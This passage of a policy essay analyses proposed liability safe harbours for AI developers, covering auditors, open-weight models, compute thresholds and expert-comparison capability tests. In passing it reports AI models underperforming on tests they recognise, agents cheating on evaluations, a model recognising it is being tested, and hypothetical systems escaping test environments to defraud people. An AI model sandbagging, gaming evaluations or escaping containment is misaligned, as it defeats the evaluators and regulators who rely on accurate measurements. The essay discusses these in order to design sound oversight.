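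Omri Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, would base the safe harbour on what companies do instead of what kind of system they build. Designers may be unable to foresee how a learning system will behave, but they can watch for unusual behaviour, build in an emergency brake, and keep repairing the system after sale. A company that failed to take these precautions would be presumed negligent. If it took them, the injured party would have to prove negligence, and products liability would no longer apply, so in that respect the company would get more protection than under Aguirre's proposal. Monitoring would also produce records that could help victims prove their case.

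Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes adding to the protection developers have under existing law. The government would license several competing private bodies, and developers could choose to be certified by one of them and audited yearly. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when others misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not compensate victims of telephone fraud. The comparison is less convincing when a model plans and carries out most of the fraud itself.

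| Scheme | What the developer must show | Who decides | If it succeeds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | The system is small, weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe | Agency or accredited auditor | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
| Scherer | The system meets published safety standards | Government agency | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
| Rachum-Twaig | It monitors the system, can stop it and keeps repairing it | A court, after the harm | The victim must prove negligence | Presumed negligence |
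| Ball | The company meets a private body's standards | Licensed private body | No tort liability for ordinary cases of misuse by others | Existing tort law |

Unlike Aguirre's safe harbour, Ball's is an immunity. If a developer carelessly failed to stop a criminal user, it would still have to pay under Aguirre's scheme, even inside a safe harbour, but could owe nothing under Ball's. Ball would keep developers liable if their own model escaped a test environment and defrauded people, so the schemes conflict mainly over misuse and less over harm that an AI system causes on its own.

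### Who audits the auditors

If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that rejects weak applications may lose customers. The safety case could then become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. A safe harbour would give developers more reason to choose lenient auditors, because approval could save them a lot of money.

Ball suggests requiring auditors to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of their staff come from the industry. The stronger safeguard in Ball's scheme is that the government can revoke the licence of a private auditor that ignores violations, and every developer it has certified then loses protection. This would give a careful company a reason to avoid a lax auditor. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so revoking one licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits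 at once, and officials might hesitate to do it. An agency could instead assign an auditor to each developer and bill the developer for the work. Developers would then be unable to choose their auditors, and the change would not cost taxpayers more.

Independent auditing of frontier AI is still at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues say the closest work to their own is the reviews by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027,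 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

These promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the White House has considered making the accord binding. The auditors are to monitor model safety in general, but a safe harbour would need a decision on whether a particular system meets a particular legal condition.

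### As shipped, or as others could change it

A developer might train a general model to refuse long tasks and claim it is passive. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model and train the refusals away. Aguirre would assume that people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model, and would not exempt open-weight models from safety criteria. Aguirre states this rule for the later system of regulation, but it fits the safe harbours too, since a system counts as passive only if it would remain so "even under modest modification".

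The rule also affects closed models, which run only on the company's servers. Aguirre would assume that these will spread too, unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure. A developer that relies on guardrails would therefore have to include evidence that thieves could not steal the weights.

Under Scherer's scheme, if a modified system caused harm, a court would hold a pre-trial hearing to find the point at which the system stopped matching the certified version. Firms responsible for the system before that point would keep their protection, and those responsible after it would be strictly liable. A designer would also lose its protection if it sold the system to a distributor without a licence forbidding modification. The scheme would work for ordinary supply chains, but a criminal who downloads a model will ignore the licence and may never be found.

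The two rules can work together. An agency would apply Aguirre's rule when deciding whether to approve a system, and refuse approval if a cheap change would give the system the missing property. A court would apply Scherer's rule when someone had made a change too large for the agency to have counted. A legislature would have to define "modest", perhaps as a sum of money or a share of the original training compute. A fixed sum would buy more each year. Ball expects any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a modification that is too expensive at approval could soon be affordable. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so the safety case would have to cover future modifications as well as present ones.

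Rachum-Twaig's duties would be even harder for developers of open models to meet. A developer cannot reliably monitor, stop or repair a copy running on a stranger's computer, so a court would probably presume it negligent. Ball thinks any liability regime would come close to strict liability for open models, because the developer could always have protected the model better by keeping it closed. This seems overstated for a fault rule, under which a court can also consider the benefits of openness, but it suggests why developers of open models would value a safe harbour.

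### Updates after approval

Ball says developers change their models almost weekly. Six people reviewed DeepMind's safety case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months. That came to roughly four person-months for only one round of comments. A model updated weekly would change about a dozen times during such a review.

Scherer would give new versions of a certified system a faster review, modelled on the approval of generic drugs. That makes sense for small repairs, but a generic drug is meant to match the original, while developers usually update a model to make it more capable. Such updates are the kind of change most likely to end a safe harbour for weakness or passivity. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar concern about DeepMind, which was working to improve some of the abilities listed as missing in its safety case. They recommend that a safety case specify what observed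 behaviour would invalidate it.

A developer could also leave a margin, as DeepMind does by setting alert thresholds below the capability levels that worry it. If a model stays under the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models built before the next regular test will stay below those levels. An agency could accept updates on the same basis, with a full review once the system crossed the threshold or a fixed period ended. Ball would avoid the problem by certifying the company instead of each model. That is less suitable for Aguirre's scheme, because a company with excellent safety practices can still build a system that is autonomous, general and highly capable.

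### When an approved case turns out to be false

Aguirre does not say what happens if an agency approves a safety case that later turns out to be wrong. Suppose the agency accepts that a system is passive, and six months later the system works alone for days and empties thousands of bank accounts. If the safe harbour stands, the victims must prove carelessness even though the system never met the condition. If it lapses retroactively, the victims have a much easier claim, but approval then protects the developer only when the agency was right.

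A developer that hid bad test results should lose the safe harbour from the start, much as Ball would withdraw protection from a deceitful company. A developer that made an honest mistake should keep it until the developer discovered the error or competent monitoring would have revealed it. If only actual knowledge counted, developers would have another reason not to look for problems. Rachum-Twaig's monitoring duty could supply the standard for competent monitoring.

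A safe harbour also needs a rule for auditors, since Aguirre's strict liability would not apply to an auditor that approved a false safety case. Making auditors pay part of the damages would give them a reason to reject weak applications. However, few could afford their share after a catastrophe, so the threat of losing accreditation would probably influence them more.

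## The compute threshold

*Keep the Future Human* doesn't give a specific number for the first safe harbour, but places it at least ten times below the caps of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for operation. The thresholds are therefore at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, and a system must stay below both. Aguirre equates 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. At full speed, those chips would take about 116 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

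A legislature could choose a lower threshold. An obvious candidate is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, because Aguirre's plan for enforcing the caps already uses them. Under that plan, companies would have to register training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and clusters of chips faster than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second would face closer checks.

### What counts towards the total

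Developers usually report the operations used to train the model itself. Aguirre's definition of Training Compute also includes every other digital computation that could have changed the model if its result had been different, unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence. If an input came from another AI model, that model's training compute counts too, and so on back through earlier models, stopping only at an input that a person has significantly changed.

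| Case | What counts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | The original training, the fine-tuning, and the preparation of data for it |
| Distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) | The training of both models |
| Data that another model wrote | The writing of the data and the training of the model that wrote it |
| Several trial models, of which people keep one | Only the one they keep |

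The usual estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters go into the formula. A model with 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters and 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens therefore uses:

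6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is just under half of the highest possible threshold. If people wrote all the text, the developer could use another 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for later training before losing the safe harbour.

A distilled model might use only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in its own training but learn from a teacher that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Customary reporting counts only the model's own training, which is a twentieth of the threshold. Aguirre's rule adds the teacher's, for a total of 2.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or about twice the threshold, even before counting the operations the teacher performed to write the training data. Aguirre's rule gives the better answer here, because under customary reporting a developer could train an enormous model, keep it in-house, and sell a capable student that qualifies for the safe harbour.

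Ordinary web text is harder to deal with. It includes a lot of unedited chatbot output, and a model trained on the web learns from some of it. Read literally, Aguirre's definition adds all the compute used to train each of those chatbots to the model's total, so a few thousand stray answers could put a hobbyist's model over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A statute would need to ignore small amounts of such text unless the developer had sought it out. Even that rule would be hard to apply, because it is often impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote a web page.

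AI systems that help with research cause the same difficulty. If a model writes part of the code for a training run, different code could have produced a different result, so the compute used to train that model counts toward the new model's total unless an engineer significantly changed the code. Discarded trials are exempt only when people decide which ones to discard, and Aguirre does not say what happens when an AI system decides. As developers hand over more of their research to AI, each new model's total will tend to include the totals of the models before it. Most frontier models would then soon exceed the threshold, but so would many small models whose developers had only used a chatbot to write their code.

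### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models a regulator should look at first. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. The developer would therefore know which liability rule to expect before paying for training, whereas the model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. The calculation takes little work, and companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

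The measure also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $70 million for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $7 million for one of 10<sup>25</sup>, at 2024 prices. They add that the measure is hard to game. A developer can adjust a model to get a particular benchmark score, but using less computation with the same methods produces a less capable model.

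More compute reduces a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. Because each of these three links is unreliable, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would undergo tests, and the results would determine which precautions the developer had to take.

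They also write that tort law "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds". They give no separate argument for this, but it fits their general view that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements. The choice between strict liability and fault has heavier and more lasting consequences, because it can decide whether an injured person gets any money.

Aguirre's scheme avoids half of this objection, because the developer of a model above the threshold can still escape strict liability in other ways. Below the threshold there is no second check, so a person injured by a system with all three properties would have to prove carelessness simply because the system was trained with less compute.

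The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that it does not, and the European Commission can place a smaller model in the same class. A liability statute could similarly presume that a system trained with little compute qualifies for the safe harbour, and let a victim rebut this by showing that the system has all three properties. Developers would lose some certainty, but they would still not have to write a safety case for the great majority of small models, which nobody would seriously claim were close to AGI.

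### The case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support any fixed threshold. Better data reduces the compute a model needs, and techniques such as distillation, step-by-step reasoning and tool use make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. A new model design could change the relationship altogether, as earlier ones have.

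Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and many much larger models scored lower. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. But the scores rose so fast that longer training probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, and the newer evidence below supports the same conclusion.

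Another complaint is that laws do not define how to count computation. Hooker asks whether a threshold applies to one model or to every model in a system that passes a task along a chain, and how to count a model made of many specialised parts. Aguirre's definition settles most of these questions by counting any computation that could have changed the output. Hooker also shows that models of biological sequences need far less computation than language models, so one threshold cannot suit both. This matters less in Aguirre's scheme, where a purely biological model would usually be exempt from strict liability because it is narrow.

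Hooker recommends a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, rather than at a fixed number, and combined with other measures of risk. This would help a regulator with a small staff by keeping the number of models to inspect manageable, but it would work badly for liability. If all developers used ten times as much computation, the threshold would rise tenfold, and the previous year's most dangerous system could enter the safe harbour without having become any safer.

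### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A developer can then reach the same level of performance with a sixth of the computation. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a model that uses L operations after t years is as capable as one that would have needed this many at the start:

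L × g<sup>t</sup>

Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, so 1.75 years had passed by December 2026. The table applies the formula to a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with a slower and a faster rate for comparison. The last column gives the threshold that would be equivalent in December 2026 to the original one in March 2025.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to a tenfold gain | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in December 2026, in March 2025 terms | Line with the same meaning in December 2026 |
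|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10 times | 12 months | 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

With training efficiency improving sixfold a year, it took about 15 months for the gains to equal the gap between the safe harbour and the cap. By December 2026, a developer could stay just inside the safe harbour and build a model that would have needed more than twice the cap's compute when Aguirre wrote. By then, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have allowed more capable models than a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> had at the start.

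The decline is probably slower under Aguirre's way of counting compute. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from training on the output of larger models, and his rule includes the compute used for those models. How much of the gain would disappear is unknown. Better designs and training methods would still weaken the threshold, however carefully compute was counted.

### Anthropic's disclosure

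On 4 December 2026, Anthropic released figures relevant to the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training, and some used much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has supported a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also said that relying on 10<sup>26</sup> alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

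There is little reason to think the figure is too low, even though a company has an interest in describing itself as efficient. The statement supports a rule that would cover more of the company's own models, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, went further the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even if it did not slow its research. Computation would remain perhaps the most important resource for that research, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data (written by models) and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

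On the customary count, then, a safe harbour at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would admit most 2026 Claude models without a safety case, unless the limit on operation excluded them. These include the kind of system for which Aguirre wanted strict liability. However, the statement does not name the models, and the most powerful ones may have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

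Anthropic's figure and Aguirre's measure probably count different things. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The published accounts describe the total for a single training run and do not mention teacher models. The table compares this way of counting with two others. Its entry for the AI Act follows a passage from the Act's preamble that Heim and Koessler quote.

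| Measure | Initial training | Later training | Writing synthetic data | Training the models that wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Anthropic's figure | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aguirre's Training Compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a model takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and an earlier model that took 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> generated part of its training data. Both are below the 10<sup>26</sup> line on Anthropic's count, but Aguirre's count adds the earlier model's compute to the newer model's, for a total of at least 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence against a 10<sup>26</sup> line that relies on customary reporting. It is much weaker evidence against Aguirre's version, which might still put many of the same models above the line.

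The disclosure also weakens the case for counting only initial training. Heim and Koessler left out later training partly because it usually took about 1% as much computation as initial training, and rarely more than 14%. It has since become a major source of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss measures a raw model before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems or write code. 机器之心 reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. A model can therefore improve a great deal after the stage that Heim and Koessler would count, although these scores do not measure how much computation the later training took.

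Kaplan warns that a limit on initial training alone would push developers towards smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, four recent Claude models behaved better the larger they were, with scores for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is preliminary, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A safe harbour that ignored later training would encourage the same shift. Aguirre's rule removes that incentive by counting both initial and later training, though it still rewards developers for keeping models small.

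### Computation after training

A model can also do better if it uses more computation while it runs, either by reasoning for longer or by attempting a problem many times and choosing the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests, using illustrative figures, that a capability which takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that works this way. Heim and Koessler, and also Hooker, cite an older estimate that improvements after initial training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training computation. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind, which would be a reason to prefer 10<sup>25</sup>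 to 10<sup>26</sup>.

Ansari finds that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US order and a British code still being developed all leave out computation during operation. Aguirre's safe harbour does limit it, but the limit of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second is generous. Making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, so the first model in the worked examples would need 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token it generated. At the limit, it could generate 25 million tokens a second, enough for 250,000 copies generating 100 tokens a second each, and they could all work on the same problem. In 116 days they would use as much computation as the safe harbour allows for training.

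It is also unclear which copies of a model to count together. Aguirre defines the rate by the computation that goes into one output after another, which suggests that two customers' unrelated conversations count separately. But for everyday use, Aguirre approximates the rate by the total speed of the computers that run the model. By that measure, a modest chatbot could lose the safe harbour if enough people used it. Yet if every conversation counts separately, a developer could present a large team of cooperating agents as thousands of small systems. The best rule would probably count together the copies that share results or work towards the same goal.

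A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot estimate the maximum rate, since anyone can run the model on as many chips as they can afford. The law could split the condition, so that the developer would have to meet the limit on training and each company hosting the model would have to meet the limit on operation. This would fit Aguirre's scheme, in which both developers and hosts are liable.

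### Checking the numbers

The benefits that Heim and Koessler describe belong mostly to the simple count. A cloud company's records can show that a customer used 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but not whether a much larger model generated the training data. To check Aguirre's total, an auditor would have to trace where the data came from, and the compute condition would no longer be the easy one to check. A legislature has to choose between a count that is easy to check but also easy to stay under, and a more robust total that takes an investigation to establish.

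The wider count is even harder because leading developers usually keep their training totals confidential. A start-up that trains on the output of another company's model therefore has no reliable figure for the compute used to train that model. The law could presume that the other company's model is above the threshold unless its developer has published a credible total. That would also give large developers' customers a reason to ask for these totals.

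Developers could also try to conceal the computation itself. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that spreading a training run over many sites could make it harder for regulators to detect, and recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. One advantage of liability law is that a court can order the developer to produce its records after a serious accident, and the developer would risk losing the safe harbour if its estimate proved false.

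Even an honestly reported compute total for one model leaves out most of the experiments behind it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead restrict all the computation a company uses to improve its AI's capabilities, and would rather include too much than too little. This measure is better for slowing progress, because discarded experiments teach researchers what works. It would be a poor test for a safe harbour, because it shows how fast a company is learning, while a victim's claim concerns the model that did the harm. A large company could be denied the safe harbour even for a small, harmless model.

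### Which developers the line would catch

Extrapolating from past growth in computation would have overestimated the number of models above the threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found no model that its developer had officially reported above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One was officially above 10<sup>25</sup>, and several others probably were. They placed the frontier then between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, and found that training computation had been growing about fourfold a year. Two more years of growth at that rate would have put the whole frontier above 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> by mid-2026, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that much of the frontier was still below 10<sup>26</sup>.

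The threshold has also become cheaper to reach. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would have cost about $32 million by the end of 2026, so more companies can afford 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The best developers, however, have less need to use that much. If two companies build equally dangerous systems, the one with better algorithms may qualify for the safe harbour while the other faces strict liability. It is odd for liability law to reward developers for making AI cheaper to train when the danger stays the same, even though cheaper training is worth encouraging.

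Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Aguirre would let an agency reduce the caps as algorithms improve, and the safe harbour would have to fall with them to stay at a tenth of their level. But if efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by March 2028 to offset the gains since March 2025. On the same price trend, a training run of that size would cost roughly $100,000, which many start-ups and university laboratories could afford. The safe harbour would then no longer protect the small developers it was meant to help, and they would need to prepare safety cases or rely on showing in court that their systems lacked one of the three properties.

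It can also make sense to raise a threshold, as Heim and Koessler would if research showed that models of a certain size posed little risk. An agency will need time to weigh this evidence, and a number written into a statute could be badly out of date before the agency finished. The simplest protection is to have the compute safe harbour lapse after a year unless the agency sets a new threshold. Developers would then lose a convenience if the agency were late, whereas a number with no expiry would exempt more dangerous systems every month.

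## Weak systems, which perform below human experts

Aguirre's second safe harbour covers weak AI, meaning AI that performs roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks. This condition concerns ability directly, while training compute is only a proxy for it. But a court could not apply the definition as it stands, because it doesn't specify which experts to compare the system with, what tools and time they get, or what happens when people use the system for tasks its developer did not intend.

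### Intended tasks and possible tasks

Suppose a company sells a tutor for school mathematics that runs on a general model. The tutor explains fractions less well than a good teacher, but it can find exploitable flaws in software as well as a professional security researcher can. The tutor counts as weak under Aguirre's wording, because nobody intends it to look for flaws. If a pupil used it to break into a bank, the bank would have to prove that the company had been careless.

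By contrast, Keep the Future Human defines strong intelligence by what a model does best, across a broad range of tasks if the model is general. A tutor that matched experts at programming, chemistry and law would be strong by that definition, even though it would still be weak at its intended task. If its only expert skill were finding flaws, it would probably not be strong under either definition.

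Developers also decide which tasks count as intended. The best models of 2026 are much better at programming than at work that requires judgement, so the maker of an expert coding agent could bring the agent's average performance below expert level by listing essay criticism as an intended task.

US products liability refers to foreseeable use, which would be a better standard here than intended use. Anyone who sells a tutor based on a general model can foresee that somebody will ask it for code. An agency could also keep a list of dangerous tasks, including finding software flaws, and test every applicant's system on them, whatever its purpose. A system would count as weak only if it performed below expert level in every foreseeable use and on every listed task. The list would have to be short, because each addition makes the test more expensive for small developers.

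### Which experts, with what tools and time

An expert could be an ordinary practitioner or one of the best in the world. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity for its comparisons, and they have about five years' experience on average. The ordinary practitioner seems the right standard for a safe harbour. If a typical security professional could break into a water company, a system that matches that person is already dangerous, even if a few people are far better.

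Comparisons with human experts depend more each year on which tools the experts use. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different set of machine-learning tasks, uses a median AI researcher working without AI as its standard. It notes that METR let people use language models on one group of tasks, which makes the people faster and the tested model look weaker. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR assigned them at random to an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight.

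If the law compared a system with experts who could use that same system, almost no system would ever reach expert level, because an expert using the system should do at least about as well as the system alone. Letting experts use last year's models would cause a milder form of the same problem, since the standard would rise as AI improved. The law should therefore compare systems with experts who have the normal tools of their profession but no generative AI, even though few professionals still work that way.

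METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Suppose an expert solves 80% of a set of problems and spends eight hours on each, while an agent solves 60% and spends one hour on each. The agent would count as weak under a test that compares only success rates, but in an eight-hour day it would solve 4.8 problems on average, while the expert would solve 0.8.

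A system with a mediocre average score can also be reliable at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a person around two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a system can be useful to a criminal who needs only one task to work, even if it is too unreliable for an honest customer who needs all of them done. For dangerous tasks, the agency should therefore look at the best of several attempts and at the kinds of task the system does well.

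### What the comparisons have found

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR pays people to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Written simply, the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours is:

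P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 77% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon alone doesn't show whether a 77% success rate is below expert level. Because METR averages only the successful human attempts, a safe-harbour test would also need to record how often the experts failed.

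When Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so a leading coding agent would probably not qualify as weak by the end of 2026.

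Kinniment and colleagues also found that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that the models have become too capable for the existing tests. METR's previous collection of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and longer tasks take more of the experts' time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

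This is less of a problem for the safe harbour than for a regulator who wants to know exactly how strong a model is. A system that solves every task the experts can solve has failed the weakness test, so nobody needs to find its upper limit. Tasks without a checkable answer are a bigger problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still fell short of people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, and that they did poorly at designing new AI evaluations. Tutoring also depends heavily on judgement, so the agency might need teachers to grade the answers without knowing which came from the machine.

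Evaluators can also make a model look weak by stopping it too early. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *More compute, more capability* by varying the number of tokens an agent could use on each task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete four times out of five, from roughly 2 hours to 14 on narrow cybersecurity tasks. If the law defined a weak system as one that completes fewer than 80% of eight-hour tasks, the same model would qualify as weak under the lower limit but not under the higher one.

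The budget affects long tasks most. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra computation than older ones, so a fixed budget becomes more misleading over time. But on HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

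Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make models look too strong, and that their performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google is better evidence. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because Naam's horizons are extrapolations, they don't show that METR's own measurements are wrong by that much. But METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its experts know less about each task than an employee would.

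Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different kinds of work. A model may do badly at messy office work and still be excellent at finding flaws in a program it can run repeatedly. The agency could let a developer use records from real tutoring to show that its product is a mediocre tutor. It should not accept the same records as evidence that the product is bad at hacking, because few tutoring sessions would reveal whether it can hack.

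### A workable test

For the tutor, the test could go as follows:

1. The agency chooses the tasks. Some are foreseeable uses, such as explaining a proof or working out why a pupil keeps making the same mistake, and others come from the list of dangerous tasks. It keeps them secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.
2. It recruits ordinary practitioners, such as maths teachers and security professionals, and gives them a fixed time and no generative AI. It records their failures as well as how long they take.
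3. It elicits the tutor's best performance. Evaluators remove the instruction to act as a tutor, supply suitable tools, and try several kinds of scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in repeated steps) on practice tasks. They then run the real tasks several times, raising the token budget until the score stops rising.
4. It compares the results with a margin for error. The tutor passes only if its score is clearly below the experts' score.
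5. It repeats the test after updates, and at fixed intervals even if the developer has changed nothing.

METR already does much of the third step. It tries scaffolding on a small set of tasks before the main test, and people check for agents that cheated or ran out of tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A model may also underperform on tests it recognises, so evaluators should look for signs of this, as METR did with GPT-5 in its *Progress Report* (2025).

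For long tasks, raising the budget until the score levels off could be very expensive. A reasonable minimum budget would be the cost of hiring the expert for the same job. If an expert charges $1,000 for an eight-hour security test, the evaluators should let the model use at least $1,000 of computation. A thief who can't find a professional willing to help might spend more than that on computation, so the agency could set the minimum several times higher for dangerous tasks.

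The margin for error determines how many tasks the test needs. Suppose experts complete 80% of the tasks and the tutor completes 70%, with one attempt at each. With 50 tasks, the 95% margin around the 10-point difference is about 17 points. The tutor might be as good as the experts, so it does not qualify. With 200 tasks, the margin is about 8 points, and the tutor qualifies.

A few odd results can also change a score. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. METR still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range, which had only six samples. The agency should therefore compare success rates at the task lengths that matter instead of relying on a single fitted number. When METR changed the test, re-estimating 14 models with new tasks and software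 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most results stayed within the earlier margins of error.

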